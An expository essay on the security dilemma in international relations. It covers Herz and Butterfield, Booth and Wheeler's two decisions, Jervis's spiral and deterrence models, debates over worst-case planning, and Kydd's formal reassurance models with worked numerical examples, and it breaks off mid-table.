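# The security dilemma between rivals who expect the worst: judging intentions, choosing a response, and whether reassurance works

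## What the security dilemma is: two decisions and a possible spiral

In international relations, the security dilemma is the position of a government that sees a rival arming, cannot be sure why, and has to respond anyway. The rival may want only to protect itself, or it may be preparing to attack. Mistakes in either direction can be dangerous, and a government that arms against a country with no hostile plans can give that country a reason to form some.

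Missile defence is a good example. In the 2000s the administration of George W. Bush said that American interceptors would protect the United States against a limited attack from "rogue states", above all Iran and North Korea. Critics in Russia, China and elsewhere saw possible cover for a first strike (Booth and Wheeler, *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, 2008). A nuclear state deters attack because some of its missiles would survive the first blow and hit back. If an American strike destroyed most of the Russian or Chinese missiles on the ground, a defence much too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few that remained. The same interceptors could serve either purpose. Even if leaders in Beijing trusted the current American president, they would have no guarantee about later ones.

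### Herz and Butterfield

The term comes from the German scholar John Herz, whose article appeared in the January 1950 issue of World Politics. The British historian Herbert Butterfield published his own version of the idea three months later in The Review of Politics.

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) starts from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the groups concerned. These groups have to worry that others will attack or dominate them, so each acquires more power to escape the power of others. That makes the others less secure and, in Herz's words, "compels them to prepare for the worst". Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power, even if none of them is malicious or mistaken.

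Butterfield (1950), in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, compared how wars look to people at the time with how they look much later. He observed that people in the middle of a fight see only the sins of the enemy. Long afterwards, the historian often finds a conflict between two sides that are each half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other perhaps too proud, and behind both a "terrible predicament". *History and Human Relations* (1951) traced the predicament to a failure of imagination. People know that their own intentions are peaceful, but they cannot imagine the fear that their power causes in others. Booth and Wheeler contrast Butterfield with Herz, for whom fear created a structure of conflict between groups. For Butterfield, the fear itself came from an inability to understand how one's own defensive moves look to the other side.

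If the structure causes the dilemma, two governments could understand each other very well and still compete, because neither can know what the other will want in ten years. Better understanding ought to help if the cause is a failure of imagination, yet Butterfield was more pessimistic than Herz. He saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming what he called "Hobbesian fear". Herz disagreed, as the article *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* recounts. Herz also thought that the dilemma explained less than Butterfield believed. He thought Nazi Germany acted from ambition, and that reassurance would not have changed that.

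Butterfield trusted historians to work out afterwards who had feared what. Booth and Wheeler doubt that they can. Historians still disagree about the motives of past governments, even with abundant documents and no deadline, so the people who had only a week to judge those motives can be partly excused for getting them wrong.

### The two decisions

Booth and Wheeler break the security dilemma into two decisions, one resting on the other.

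Decision-makers first face a dilemma of interpretation, in which they must judge whether another state's military developments are only for self-protection or are meant to change the existing order to that state's advantage. They then face a dilemma of response. However uncertain their judgement, they must choose between signalling that they will respond in kind, to deter the other state, and signalling reassurance. Both are dilemmas in the strict sense because the government has to choose between alternatives that are usually unattractive.

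Britain faced both levels of the dilemma in the mid-1930s. The government was unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted. It could confront rising German power and risk inflaming a nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had already stoked. Or it could reassure Germany about its place in Europe by accepting its new military status, and risk letting it get ahead if an arms race developed. The government could not choose well between these responses without knowing what Germany wanted. Logically, a government finishes interpreting its rival's intentions before it responds, but Booth and Wheeler add that in practice a rational government never stops interpreting.

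These decisions may lead to a security paradox, in which two or more actors, each seeking only its own safety, raise the tension between them and leave everyone less secure. Booth and Wheeler complain that many writers confuse this result with the dilemma that produced it. Even Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who did most to develop the idea of the security dilemma from the mid-1970s onwards, told an interviewer in 2014 that he had treated the dilemma and the spiral as the same thing. The distinction matters because a government can face the dilemma, judge its rival correctly, respond sensibly and never enter a spiral.

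### Why better information does not settle the matter

Booth and Wheeler call the underlying condition "unresolvable uncertainty" and trace it to both the weapons and the people.

The same weapons can serve defense or attack. A shield looks defensive, but a soldier who also carries a sword can use the shield to get close enough to strike. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States have fewer measures of that kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would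 bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was right that the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but he adds that the British tended to overlook how the Royal Navy threatened German trade and colonies in every quarrel.

The second source is what philosophers call the problem of other minds. No government can get fully inside the heads of another government's leaders. Secrecy and deliberate deception make this worse, and so does the high degree of confidence that security planners want before they will rely on a guess. Even a correct reading of today's leaders would leave open what their successors will want. (The problem applies only where somebody has intentions to misread. A pandemic may be frightening, but it poses no security dilemma.)

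Jervis describes two failures of empathy that reinforce each other. Leaders do not see that their own arms, which they want only for protection, may alarm others. They therefore fail to see that the others may be arming out of alarm. He illustrates this with a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, the Western military alliance. Senator Tom Connally suggested that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed, and said that any nation claiming that the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical saying that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only show aggressive intent. But a frightened Soviet government would also have objected, so the objection was poor evidence of either motive.

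### Two ways of being wrong

Misplaced suspicion means treating a frightened rival as an aggressor. It leads to hostility that neither side originally intended, along with arms spending, lost cooperation and a greater risk of war. Misplaced trust is the opposite mistake of treating an aggressor as a frightened rival, which exposes a state to coercion or attack.

Between the wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did. It kept a larger army than Britain in the years just after 1918 and moved quickly against German assertiveness, and Jervis thinks this may have created needless hostility in the 1920s. The British were more hopeful that conciliation could bring Germany to support the existing order. Their reading of the First World War had made them alert to the danger of turning a peaceful state into an enemy, so they were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct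 limited and legitimate grievances. This awareness of the security dilemma contributed to a policy that Jervis considers well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but which he concludes "helped destroy Europe".

Which error a government should fear more depends a good deal on how much a betrayal would hurt. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit, a poorer but certain meal, and then the others get nothing. Although they would all like the stag best, the hunt can still fail because a hunter who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit. If missing dinner means starving, he may go even when he trusts them fairly well.

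States differ in the same way. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had made its intentions plain. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, which threatened them. Americans divided along similar lines over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would mean almost certain catastrophe. The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the bomb.

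### Jervis's spiral and deterrence models

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis turned the two errors into two models of how conflicts start. Booth and Wheeler review both models in an essay for H-Diplo | ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022).

The spiral model draws mainly on Butterfield. In this model, both sides are afraid, and each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. They need to signal their peaceful intent more clearly, in words and actions, but they must first recognise that they may be in a spiral. The deterrence model develops Herz's point about Nazi Germany. In this model, one side is ambitious, concessions encourage it to demand more, and only firmness will contain it. Many people drew this lesson from the 1930s and applied it in the Cold War.

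Suppose a rival adds twenty divisions and denounces one's alliances. Under the spiral model, the rival is acting out of fear, and a threat will frighten it further. Under the deterrence model, it is testing its neighbours, and a conciliatory gesture will encourage it. The policy that would help in one case does harm in the other. Experience may not correct a wrong choice. If a government responds with threats and the rival arms still more, a believer in the spiral model will conclude that the threats provoked it, while a believer in deterrence will conclude that they were too weak.

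Critics have objected that the pair is too simple, because it sorts states into those that seek security and those that are, in the political scientist Charles Glaser's word, "greedy". Some states believe they can be secure only by expanding. Jervis himself gives the example of the French government, the Directory, in 1799. It wanted to keep the Revolution's earlier gains and sought no new conquests, but it believed that only an offensive would break up the coalition against it. France's neighbours therefore faced an invasion even though its motive was defensive.

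Jervis came to accept that a state could be fearful and ambitious at once, or differ from one issue to the next. The United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in controlling nuclear arms while each tried to undermine the other's political system. He called their relationship a "deep security dilemma". Booth and Wheeler question whether it was really a security dilemma, and their objection has merit, because if each side truly needs the other to be insecure, clearing up misunderstandings will not help them much.

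### When the dilemma is severe and when it is mild

Jervis singles out two variables that affect how strong the dilemma is: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divides this into a question about spending and a question about timing. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence, an arms race tends to slow down and stop, because each reaction is smaller than the move that prompted it. If striking first with existing forces works better than waiting, a crisis can turn into a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

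Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as which one actually has it. Bismarck's short and decisive wars persuaded European statesmen that attack had the advantage. In the years before 1914 they armed quickly, recruited allies in advance and worried about moving second. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis remarks that if the combatants had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

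The second variable, whether offensive and defensive postures can be told apart, can do more to weaken the dilemma. When they can, peaceful states can recognise one another, aggressors reveal themselves early by the weapons they buy, and governments can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. The two variables combine as follows.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
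|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | The dilemma is at its worst. Peaceful states may have to behave like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but one side's gain in safety costs the other little. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | A peaceful state can show what it is, but may find pure defence too expensive and buy offensive arms anyway. | Hardly any dilemma is left. Peaceful states can protect themselves without menacing others. |

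People have long disagreed about whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart in practice. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that practical people could see that some weapons were well to one side or the other, even without a fine line between them. Jervis leans towards Simon's view and proposes mobility as a rough test, since a fort or a fixed gun cannot occupy another country.

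But he also records cases in which defenses make it easier to attack. Anti-aircraft missiles are useful only when enemy aircraft come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Fortifications can also free a state to attack somewhere else. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once fortifications kept the French out of Germany, the countries of Central Europe would begin to think differently about their foreign policies.

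Nobody can defend against a large nuclear attack, but Jervis argues that nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a defensive advantage, provided that each side keeps forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate. Both sides can have such forces at once, and neither then gains by striking first. Missile defence is so contentious because, although it would ordinarily be considered the most defensive of systems, it threatens the rival's ability to retaliate, on which this stability depends. Jervis counts the treaty against anti-ballistic missiles among the rare agreements to ban weapons useful for attack.

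### When a government has made up its mind

Booth and Wheeler argue that once a government decides another state is a definite threat, it faces a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. This limit on the concept is important for rivals who expect the worst of each other. It is reasonable up to a point, because a dilemma of interpretation requires two plausible interpretations, and a government convinced of the threat only has to decide how best to resist it.

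The conviction may be false, however, as Booth and Wheeler acknowledge. Two governments may each want only to keep what they have, yet be certain that the other means to attack. On this definition, neither faces a security dilemma. Each sees a strategic challenge, arms to meet it, and treats the other's arming as confirmation. An outsider who could read both governments' archives would call the result a security paradox, while the governments themselves would think they were being prudent. So the participants don't see the dilemma in the situation where they most need to see it.

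Their remark that rational interpretation never stops is a partial answer, because it means that a judgment that a rival is hostile should stay open to revision. It helps less against a bad-faith belief, a settled belief in a rival's hostility that explains away even friendly acts. A government with such a belief may collect evidence for years and find that all of it seems to confirm the rival's hostility.

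Booth and Wheeler's remedy is "security dilemma sensibility", which they define as the intention and capacity to see that another state's military intentions may be complex, that fear may play a part in them, and that one's own actions may have provoked the fear. Their chief example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who came to understand how threatening Soviet forces looked from the West. The definition does not require states to presume that a rival is innocent. It has to let them conclude that the rival really is aggressive, or states that followed it could repeat Britain's mistake of the 1930s. It gives no test for telling a frightened state from an ambitious one, so at most it keeps the question open. Jervis suspected that decision-makers are more often too vigilant than not vigilant enough, and thought they would be wise to correct for this.

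How much hope to place in such correction depends on broader assumptions about politics, which Booth and Wheeler sort into three "logics". Transcender logic holds that human societies can remake themselves, so a community of trust is possible in principle. Its best evidence is Western Europe, where states that fought each other for centuries no longer aim weapons at one another. Mitigator logic accepts that anarchy will last but expects rules, institutions and habits of restraint to reduce the competition, at least for a time. Booth and Wheeler place the most promising work on the border between these two.

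Jervis moved somewhat in the same direction. In 1982 he thought that cooperative arrangements such as the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe might eventually undermine themselves. By 2002 he was citing the group of rich democracies centered on the United States, Western Europe and Japan as proof that peace could exist without a central authority or coercion. Fatalists deny that rivals in general can reach such a peace. They hold that states under anarchy cannot trust one another, that competition for power is permanent, and that a prudent government plans for a hostile rival whatever the rival says about itself.

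## Reasons for assuming the worst about a rival

A government may plan for a hostile rival without believing that the rival is hostile, much as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Another may have weighed the evidence and decided that an attack is likely, and a third may treat any evidence as a sign of attack. All three buy the same weapons, so they may look identical from outside. Writers on the security dilemma often fail to distinguish them, but an act that would calm one of these governments might do nothing for the others.

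### Three views behind the same policy

A worst-case planner who is unsure about a rival works out the worst thing that could happen under each policy and chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad, however unlikely that result is. Such a planner may arm even while believing that the rival is probably peaceful, so evidence of peaceful intentions makes no difference. To reassure this planner, the rival has to change what it is able to do, for example by pulling back the forces that would make an attack succeed or by accepting arrangements that leave the planner able to hit back.

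Other governments do weigh likelihoods and have concluded that the rival is probably hostile. They might put the chance at 80 per cent and be willing to lower it if they see evidence. To reassure them, the rival has to do things that a hostile state would be unlikely to do, and keep doing them until the estimate has fallen far enough to change the policy.

A belief that the rival is acting in bad faith is harder to deal with. The believer sees a threat if the rival arms, but puts disarmament down to lack of money or a trick. Ole Holsti found this pattern in John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State for most of the 1950s. More friendly acts of the same kind don't help, because the believer already has an explanation for them. Reassurance would first have to change how the believer interprets evidence. Asking the believer to say in advance what a peaceful rival would do might help,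 since it is harder to explain away an act that one has named as the test. If that fails, the rival may have to wait for somebody else to take office.

### A worked example

A simple numerical example shows how the planner's rule differs from an estimate. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and arming, and one values the possible results as follows.

| | The rival restrains itself | The rival arms |
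|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains itself** | 3 (mutual restraint) | 0 (the rival exploits it) |
| **The state arms** | 2 (it exploits the rival) | 1 (mutual arming) |

This state is trustworthy in the sense used in formal models, meaning that it prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint. An untrustworthy state has the opposite preference and arms regardless of what it expects the other side to do. We assume for now that a trustworthy rival will restrain itself and an untrustworthy one will arm, and let *p* be the probability that the rival is trustworthy.

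Restraint is then worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) on average, which is 3*p*. Arming is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than one half. The trust threshold is one half because restraint earns one point more than arming if the rival is trustworthy and one point less if it isn't.

A state that weighs probabilities will therefore change its policy as its estimate of *p* changes. At *p* = 0.2 it arms, because arming is worth 1.2 and restraint only 0.6. At *p* = 0.9 it restrains itself, because restraint is worth 2.7 and arming only 1.9.

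The worst-case planner ignores *p* and compares the lowest number in each row. That number is 0 for restraint and 1 for arming, so the planner arms, even at *p* = 0.99, where restraint averages 2.97 and arming averages 1.99. How the government interprets its rival's intentions no longer affects its response, so it could stop gathering intelligence on those intentions without changing its policy. If two trustworthy states both plan this way, both arm, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3. This security paradox can arise even when each state thinks the other is probably trustworthy.

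The threshold for trust rises with the harm from being exploited. Suppose that exploitation means conquest and is worth −9 instead of 0. Misplaced trust now loses ten points while well-placed trust still gains one, so the threshold rises to ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent. A state in this position is hard to reassure and might be mistaken for a worst-case planner, but unlike a worst-case planner, it would restrain itself if it were 95 per cent sure that its trust was well placed.

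Worst-case planning also favours arms only because being exploited has the lowest value in the table. If mutual arming tended to end in nuclear war, a state might value it at −1, below being exploited. The worst result would then be in the arming row, and a cautious planner would choose restraint. People who say that prudence requires arms have usually already assumed that being exploited is the worst outcome.

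The example leaves out the rival's own fear. A trustworthy rival may arm because it distrusts the state that is judging it. If a trustworthy rival has only a 60 per cent chance of showing restraint, *p* has to exceed five sixths before restraint is the better choice for the state. If the chance is below one half, restraint is the worse choice even when the state is certain of the rival's motives. Reassurance therefore has to persuade the rival that it is safe, as well as show that the rival is peaceful.

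### "Because the worst is possible"

The best-known statement of the pessimists' rule comes from Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993) of states that "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Booth and Wheeler quote the line as unqualified general advice to anyone responsible for a country's security. But Posen was describing only states whose offensive and defensive forces are more or less identical, such as neighbours who rely on tanks both to attack and to stop other tanks.

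Posen applied the idea to the peoples who had to protect themselves after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Their armies were mostly infantry with simple weapons, and such armies fight well when their soldiers feel strongly that they belong together. A neighbour's national feeling therefore looked like a military asset. Each group judged what its neighbours might do with that asset by how they had behaved the last time nobody restrained them, but the records were poor. The old regimes had suppressed or manipulated the history of earlier rivalries. Families had passed down their own versions, which became more exaggerated with retelling, and politicians then used these in speeches to rouse supporters.

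Posen calls the result a worst-case analysis, but it differs from the planner's rule in the example because these groups based their high estimate of danger on evidence, though most of it was unreliable. More accurate history might in principle have lowered the estimate, but Posen expected that it would be very difficult to prove a neighbour harmless.

Posen's cases also weaken the general rule. The worst was possible wherever the old order had collapsed, but Serbs and Slovenes had a short clash, Armenians and Azeris fought a long war, and Russians and Ukrainians were getting along fairly well in 1993. A possibility present in every case cannot explain these differences. Posen explains them partly by geography. When some members of a group live surrounded by another group's territory, the rest of their group may think that only a quick offensive can save them. A government that used this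 argument would be estimating how likely war is.

### Offensive realism and the reply from probability

Realism explains international politics mainly by power and by competition under anarchy. John Mearsheimer's version, offensive realism, extends the pessimism to all great powers. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) starts from premises that many realists would accept: states live under anarchy, great powers always have some ability to attack one another, and none can be certain the others won't. Mearsheimer does not need to assume that any of them is wicked. He concludes that a state that wants to survive should gain as much power as it can, ideally enough to dominate its region, because power is the only protection that does not depend on somebody else's goodwill.

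Mearsheimer had published much of his argument before the book came out, and Brooks (1997) had already replied to it in *Dueling Realisms*. Brooks criticises both Mearsheimer and Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, from which offensive realism grew. He objects that their conclusion does not follow from anarchy. If an attack is unlikely and full preparation is expensive, a rational government might accept slightly less than full safety. Brooks argues that a government that never accepts this is also following minimax, the worst-case planner's rule of choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. He thinks that this rule, not anarchy, "performs the bulk of the explanatory work" in neorealism. He adds that neorealists criticise older realists for relying on a theory of human nature, yet themselves assume that leaders are by nature very fearful.

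One reason to assume the worst about a rival is that war can destroy a state, as Mearsheimer stresses, whereas commercial competition seldom does. Because the loss could be so terrible, a state needs more confidence, perhaps far more, that a rival is peaceful before trusting it. The probability of an attack still matters, however.

Brooks also considers the economic cost of permanent readiness. A country's military strength in twenty years will depend on its economy, so a government that weakens the economy to pay for arms is safer now but less safe later. He cites North Korea, and the Soviet Union until the mid-1980s, as states that put military preparedness well ahead of economic capacity. In the version of realism he prefers, which he calls postclassical, governments can trade one for the other. They estimate the danger of war from technology, geography and economic pressures as well as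 from the balance of forces.

Brooks leaves open whether real governments behave as neorealists assume, but he mentions one psychological reason they might. According to prospect theory, which describes how people actually treat risk, people value cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to zero far more than cutting it from 20 per cent to 10. If leaders think this way, they will give a rival little credit for halving the danger it poses, and will see a real change only if it removes the danger altogether. This would make their demand for certainty understandable, but no more rational.

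A government can take the danger of war seriously without adopting minimax, which judges each option only by its worst outcome. Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, holds that states must treat war, conquest and annihilation as real possibilities, but that realists need not insist that war is likely. A government could accept this and still ask how likely war is before deciding how much to spend.

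### Intentions that may change

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a declining state may fear a rising neighbour even if it is fairly sure the neighbour is peaceful today. In twenty years the neighbour could have a different government and much greater power, so the declining state may be tempted to confront it while it can still win. Clearing up today's misunderstandings would not remove that temptation.

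Brooks's distinction also applies to this argument. Preventive war is risky and costly, so it adds to a state's security only if there is a significant probability, not just a possibility, that the rising power will use force once it is dominant.

Ukraine is a hard case for the optimists, however. In 1997 Brooks listed it among the states that had recently put their economies ahead of maximum protection from possible rivals. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. This is strong evidence for Copeland's premise that peaceful relations today are a poor guide to relations a generation later. It is weaker evidence for worst-case planning, since anyone who acts on probabilities will sometimes lose. The better lesson is that an estimate of a rival's intentions has to cover the whole period in which a state will be exposed. A rival that seems 90 per cent likely to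 stay peaceful this year may be much less likely to do so over thirty years. Personal trust between leaders is therefore of limited use, and limits on forces that a successor could not quickly rebuild will reassure for longer than the current leader's assurance.

### Intentions that nobody can see

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that governments cannot be confident about each other's intentions, even present ones. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) rejects both usual sources of evidence, a state's domestic character and its behaviour. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief from May 2015, makes the same case in shorter form.

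Rosato defines intentions as plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know these plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them. It is also hard to infer the plans from a state's general goals. Historians who have the archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany sought security or dominance, and a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating a rival. Rosato also doubts that a shared ideology is good evidence of peaceful intentions. Germany, which he counts as a liberal power, fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War, and he says that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. But many scholars would not call the Kaiser's Germany liberal, and liberal theorists hold that it matters a great deal whether both sides in a quarrel are democracies.

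Rosato argues that behaviour is no better a guide to intentions. Great powers seldom make significant arms cuts, because cuts would leave them exposed and might make them look weak. They have several missions at once, so they need a mixture of weapons and cannot buy defensive ones just to show that they are peaceful. The Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations did not require members to renounce force explicitly and did not allow penalties for breaking the rules, so membership proved little. Past conduct is informative only if the leader, the goals and the circumstances are all still the same. Aggressors have reason to look peaceful and peaceful states may want to look tough, so states discount what others say. Rosato concludes that if China completes its rise, intense competition with the United States is "virtually inevitable", and that neither side will be able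 to say or do much about it.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and two other scholars replied to Rosato in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2015). Rosato gives good reasons to think that no sign of peaceful intent is conclusive, but his conclusion requires the stronger claim that such signs are almost worthless, or that states cannot safely act on anything short of near-certainty. In the worked example, a state restrains itself when it is 51 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful. It needs to be nearly sure only if being exploited would be ruinous, and then the stakes explain its caution as much as the uncertainty does.

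If great powers rarely cut their arms because cuts are dangerous, as he argues, then observers should learn more from an actual cut than from a promise that carries little risk, which counts against his own position.

In a 2021 book, Rosato examined cases that other scholars treat as examples of mutual trust, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States and the end of the Cold War. He found that the governments still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. This is a useful correction to optimistic accounts of those periods, but reassurance could still have worked. States can hold back while mistrusting each other, as long as their trust is above the required threshold, and the rivals did not go to war with each other in either of these two cases.

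### What needless competition costs

Glaser made the broader case against pessimism in *Realists as Optimists* (1994), twenty years before the exchange with Rosato. He accepted anarchy and uncertainty but argued that they often favour cooperation. A state that enters an arms race may lose it. Even if it keeps pace, its rival may end up better armed and more frightened, and so more dangerous. A peaceful rival may also conclude that the state is greedy. A government has to weigh these risks against the real risk of being cheated under an arms agreement.

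In the worked example, Glaser's argument lowers the value of mutual arming. If mutual arming is worth half a point instead of one, the trust threshold drops from one half to one third. Glaser applied similar reasoning to the United States and China, which Rosato considers doomed to compete, in *Will China's Rise Lead to War?*, a 2011 Foreign Affairs article. The Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons protect each country from conquest by the other, so each can defend itself without greatly threatening the other. Taiwan was the main exception he worried about.

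Lin (2012) observes that governments are most likely to exaggerate a threat when they have little information and their analysts assume the worst about an enemy's capabilities. He gives a Cold War example, quoting President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown how many missiles the enemy really had. Johnson said that American guesses had been "way off" and that the country had been building things it did not need. He put spending on the space programme at between 35 and 40 billion dollars and thought the photographs alone were worth ten times as much.

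Analysts who assume the worst in their estimates can come to believe, without noticing, what they had assumed only for planning. The president is then given a precautionary figure as the actual number of Soviet missiles. In this case the error was unusually easy to correct because analysts could count missiles in satellite photographs, though Johnson could not have learned from those photographs what Soviet leaders meant to do with the missiles.

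Competition is needless only if the rival would otherwise have left one alone. Shiping Tang makes this condition part of the concept in *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009), which argues that a true security dilemma exists only when neither side has malign intentions, anarchy leaves both uncertain and afraid, and both have accumulated some power that they could use to attack. If one side does mean harm, the other has reason to arm, and reassuring the aggressor may be a mistake. This is a problem for offensive realists, because the more they portray great powers as looking for chances to take advantage of one another, the less they can blame a security dilemma for the resulting conflict.

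Tang's definition depends on what both sides actually want, which neither government can check, so it is more useful to a historian than to a minister with a decision to make. Like Booth and Wheeler's definition, it also leaves out two peaceful governments that are each certain that the other is hostile, because neither is in doubt.

### Spirals that grow from certainty

The pessimists and their critics mostly agree that uncertainty drives the competition, but they disagree about how much uncertainty a state can tolerate. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on China, questions whether uncertainty is the driver in *Racism and security dilemmas* (International Politics, 2023). He argues that the main feature of security dilemmas is inaccurate certainty, about one's own side as well as the other.

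In the usual account, anarchy leads to uncertainty, and uncertainty leads to a spiral. Johnston points out that this also requires fear of the other side. Not knowing what someone intends isn't frightening in itself, since people live beside strangers all the time. Fear is an emotional and social state, and Johnston looks for its source in how groups distinguish themselves from outsiders. As members feel more different from another group, they grow more certain about what its people are like. He credits earlier work for the idea that states may even cling to the belief that another state is malicious, because it helps keep their own identity secure.

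Racism is Johnston's leading example because it is a wrong belief that people hold with great confidence. Racists believe that members of another group have inborn traits, which can include malign intent. If the supposed danger lies in a country's people, no change of government or policy could make that country safe. Johnston draws on ideas of racial and ethnic difference in both the United States and China. He cites a social media post by Senator Marsha Blackburn as the kind of racial generalisation that undermines some American hawks' claim to distinguish between the Communist Party and the Chinese people.

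Randall Schweller suggested in 2010 that an intense security dilemma can develop from uncertainty into "misplaced certainty". Johnston goes further and holds that inaccurate certainty is there all along. Schweller's weaker claim is easier to accept, because Britain's government in the mid-1930s was unsure about Hitler, which is hard to fit into a theory in which certainty is always present. Johnston knew of no scholar who had turned Booth and Wheeler's components into indicators for tracking how often security dilemmas occur and how they develop. His claim that inaccurate certainty is their main characteristic therefore rests on psychological theory and selected evidence from two countries.

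Even the weaker version changes what reassurance has to do. Two states that arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions can help by revealing more about themselves, but if each is wrongly sure that the other is hostile, new information goes to people who don't think they need it. Their certainty about their own innocence makes the problem worse, as when Acheson took objections to the NATO treaty as a sign of the objector's guilt.

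## What formal models say reassurance can achieve

A government willing to revise its opinion of a rival must still decide how much any one act should change that opinion. Formal models treat this as a calculation. The modeller specifies what each side can do and how it ranks the outcomes, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Much of the formal work on reassurance builds on that of the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who asked how two peaceful states could come to fear each other without either making a mistake, and later how they might overcome that fear.

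### How two trustworthy states can spiral

Butterfield blamed the spiral on a failure of imagination, and later writers often blamed psychological bias. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) modeled an arms race and found that suspicion can grow without any bias. A military build-up gives other states good reason to be more afraid, even if they interpret the evidence perfectly.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy. It also believes that half of all trustworthy states in the rival's position would arm out of fear, and that nine in ten untrustworthy ones would arm. Out of 100 such rivals, 60 are trustworthy and 30 of those arm, while 40 are untrustworthy and 36 of those arm. If the state sees its rival arming, the chance that the rival is trustworthy falls to 30 out of 66, or 45 per cent.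 The trust threshold in the earlier payoff example was one half, so the state would have shown restraint before the build-up but will arm after it. The rival then sees the state arming and makes the same calculation about it.

Unlike Acheson, the state in this example allows generously for its rival's fear, but it still becomes more suspicious. Teaching leaders to empathise would therefore slow the spiral but might not stop it.

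In the same example, restraint can build trust. Thirty of the trustworthy rivals hold back from arming, but only four of the untrustworthy ones do, so a state that sees its rival hold back should raise its trust to 88 per cent. Kydd's article also considers when states that want only security can calm fears by not building. But untrustworthy states can make the same calculation. If holding back earns that much trust, more of them will hold back for a while and attack later, and restraint will then be weaker evidence of trustworthiness.

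### The reassurance game

Kydd addressed this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed his answer in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his model, two states interact over two rounds, and each knows its own type but not the other's. In each round, both choose simultaneously between restraint and arming. After the first round, each sees what the other did and revises its beliefs. The first round can matter more or less than the second, depending on its stakes.

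In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out the game with convenient numbers. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual restraint, 1 from exploiting a rival, 0 from mutual arming and −1 from being exploited. Each of these payoffs is one point lower than in the earlier example, so the trust threshold is still one half. An untrustworthy state gets 2 from exploiting a rival and only 1 from mutual restraint. It will certainly arm in the second round, because that round is the last. In the first round, it chooses between taking a smaller gain immediately and showing restraint to get a larger one later.

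An early concession therefore separates trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones only if the stakes are low enough that a trustworthy state will risk being exploited, and high enough that an untrustworthy state will not give up the chance to exploit. The table applies this to two states whose trust in each other is only 0.2. It assumes that each expects a trustworthy rival to show restraint and an untrustworthy one to arm, and that a state that arms in the first round is not trusted at all in the second.

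| First-round stakes, as a share of the second round | Trustworthy state: value of restraint / arming | Untrustworthy state: value of restraint / arming | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.12 | Untrustworthy states fake restraint |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | The concession separates the types |
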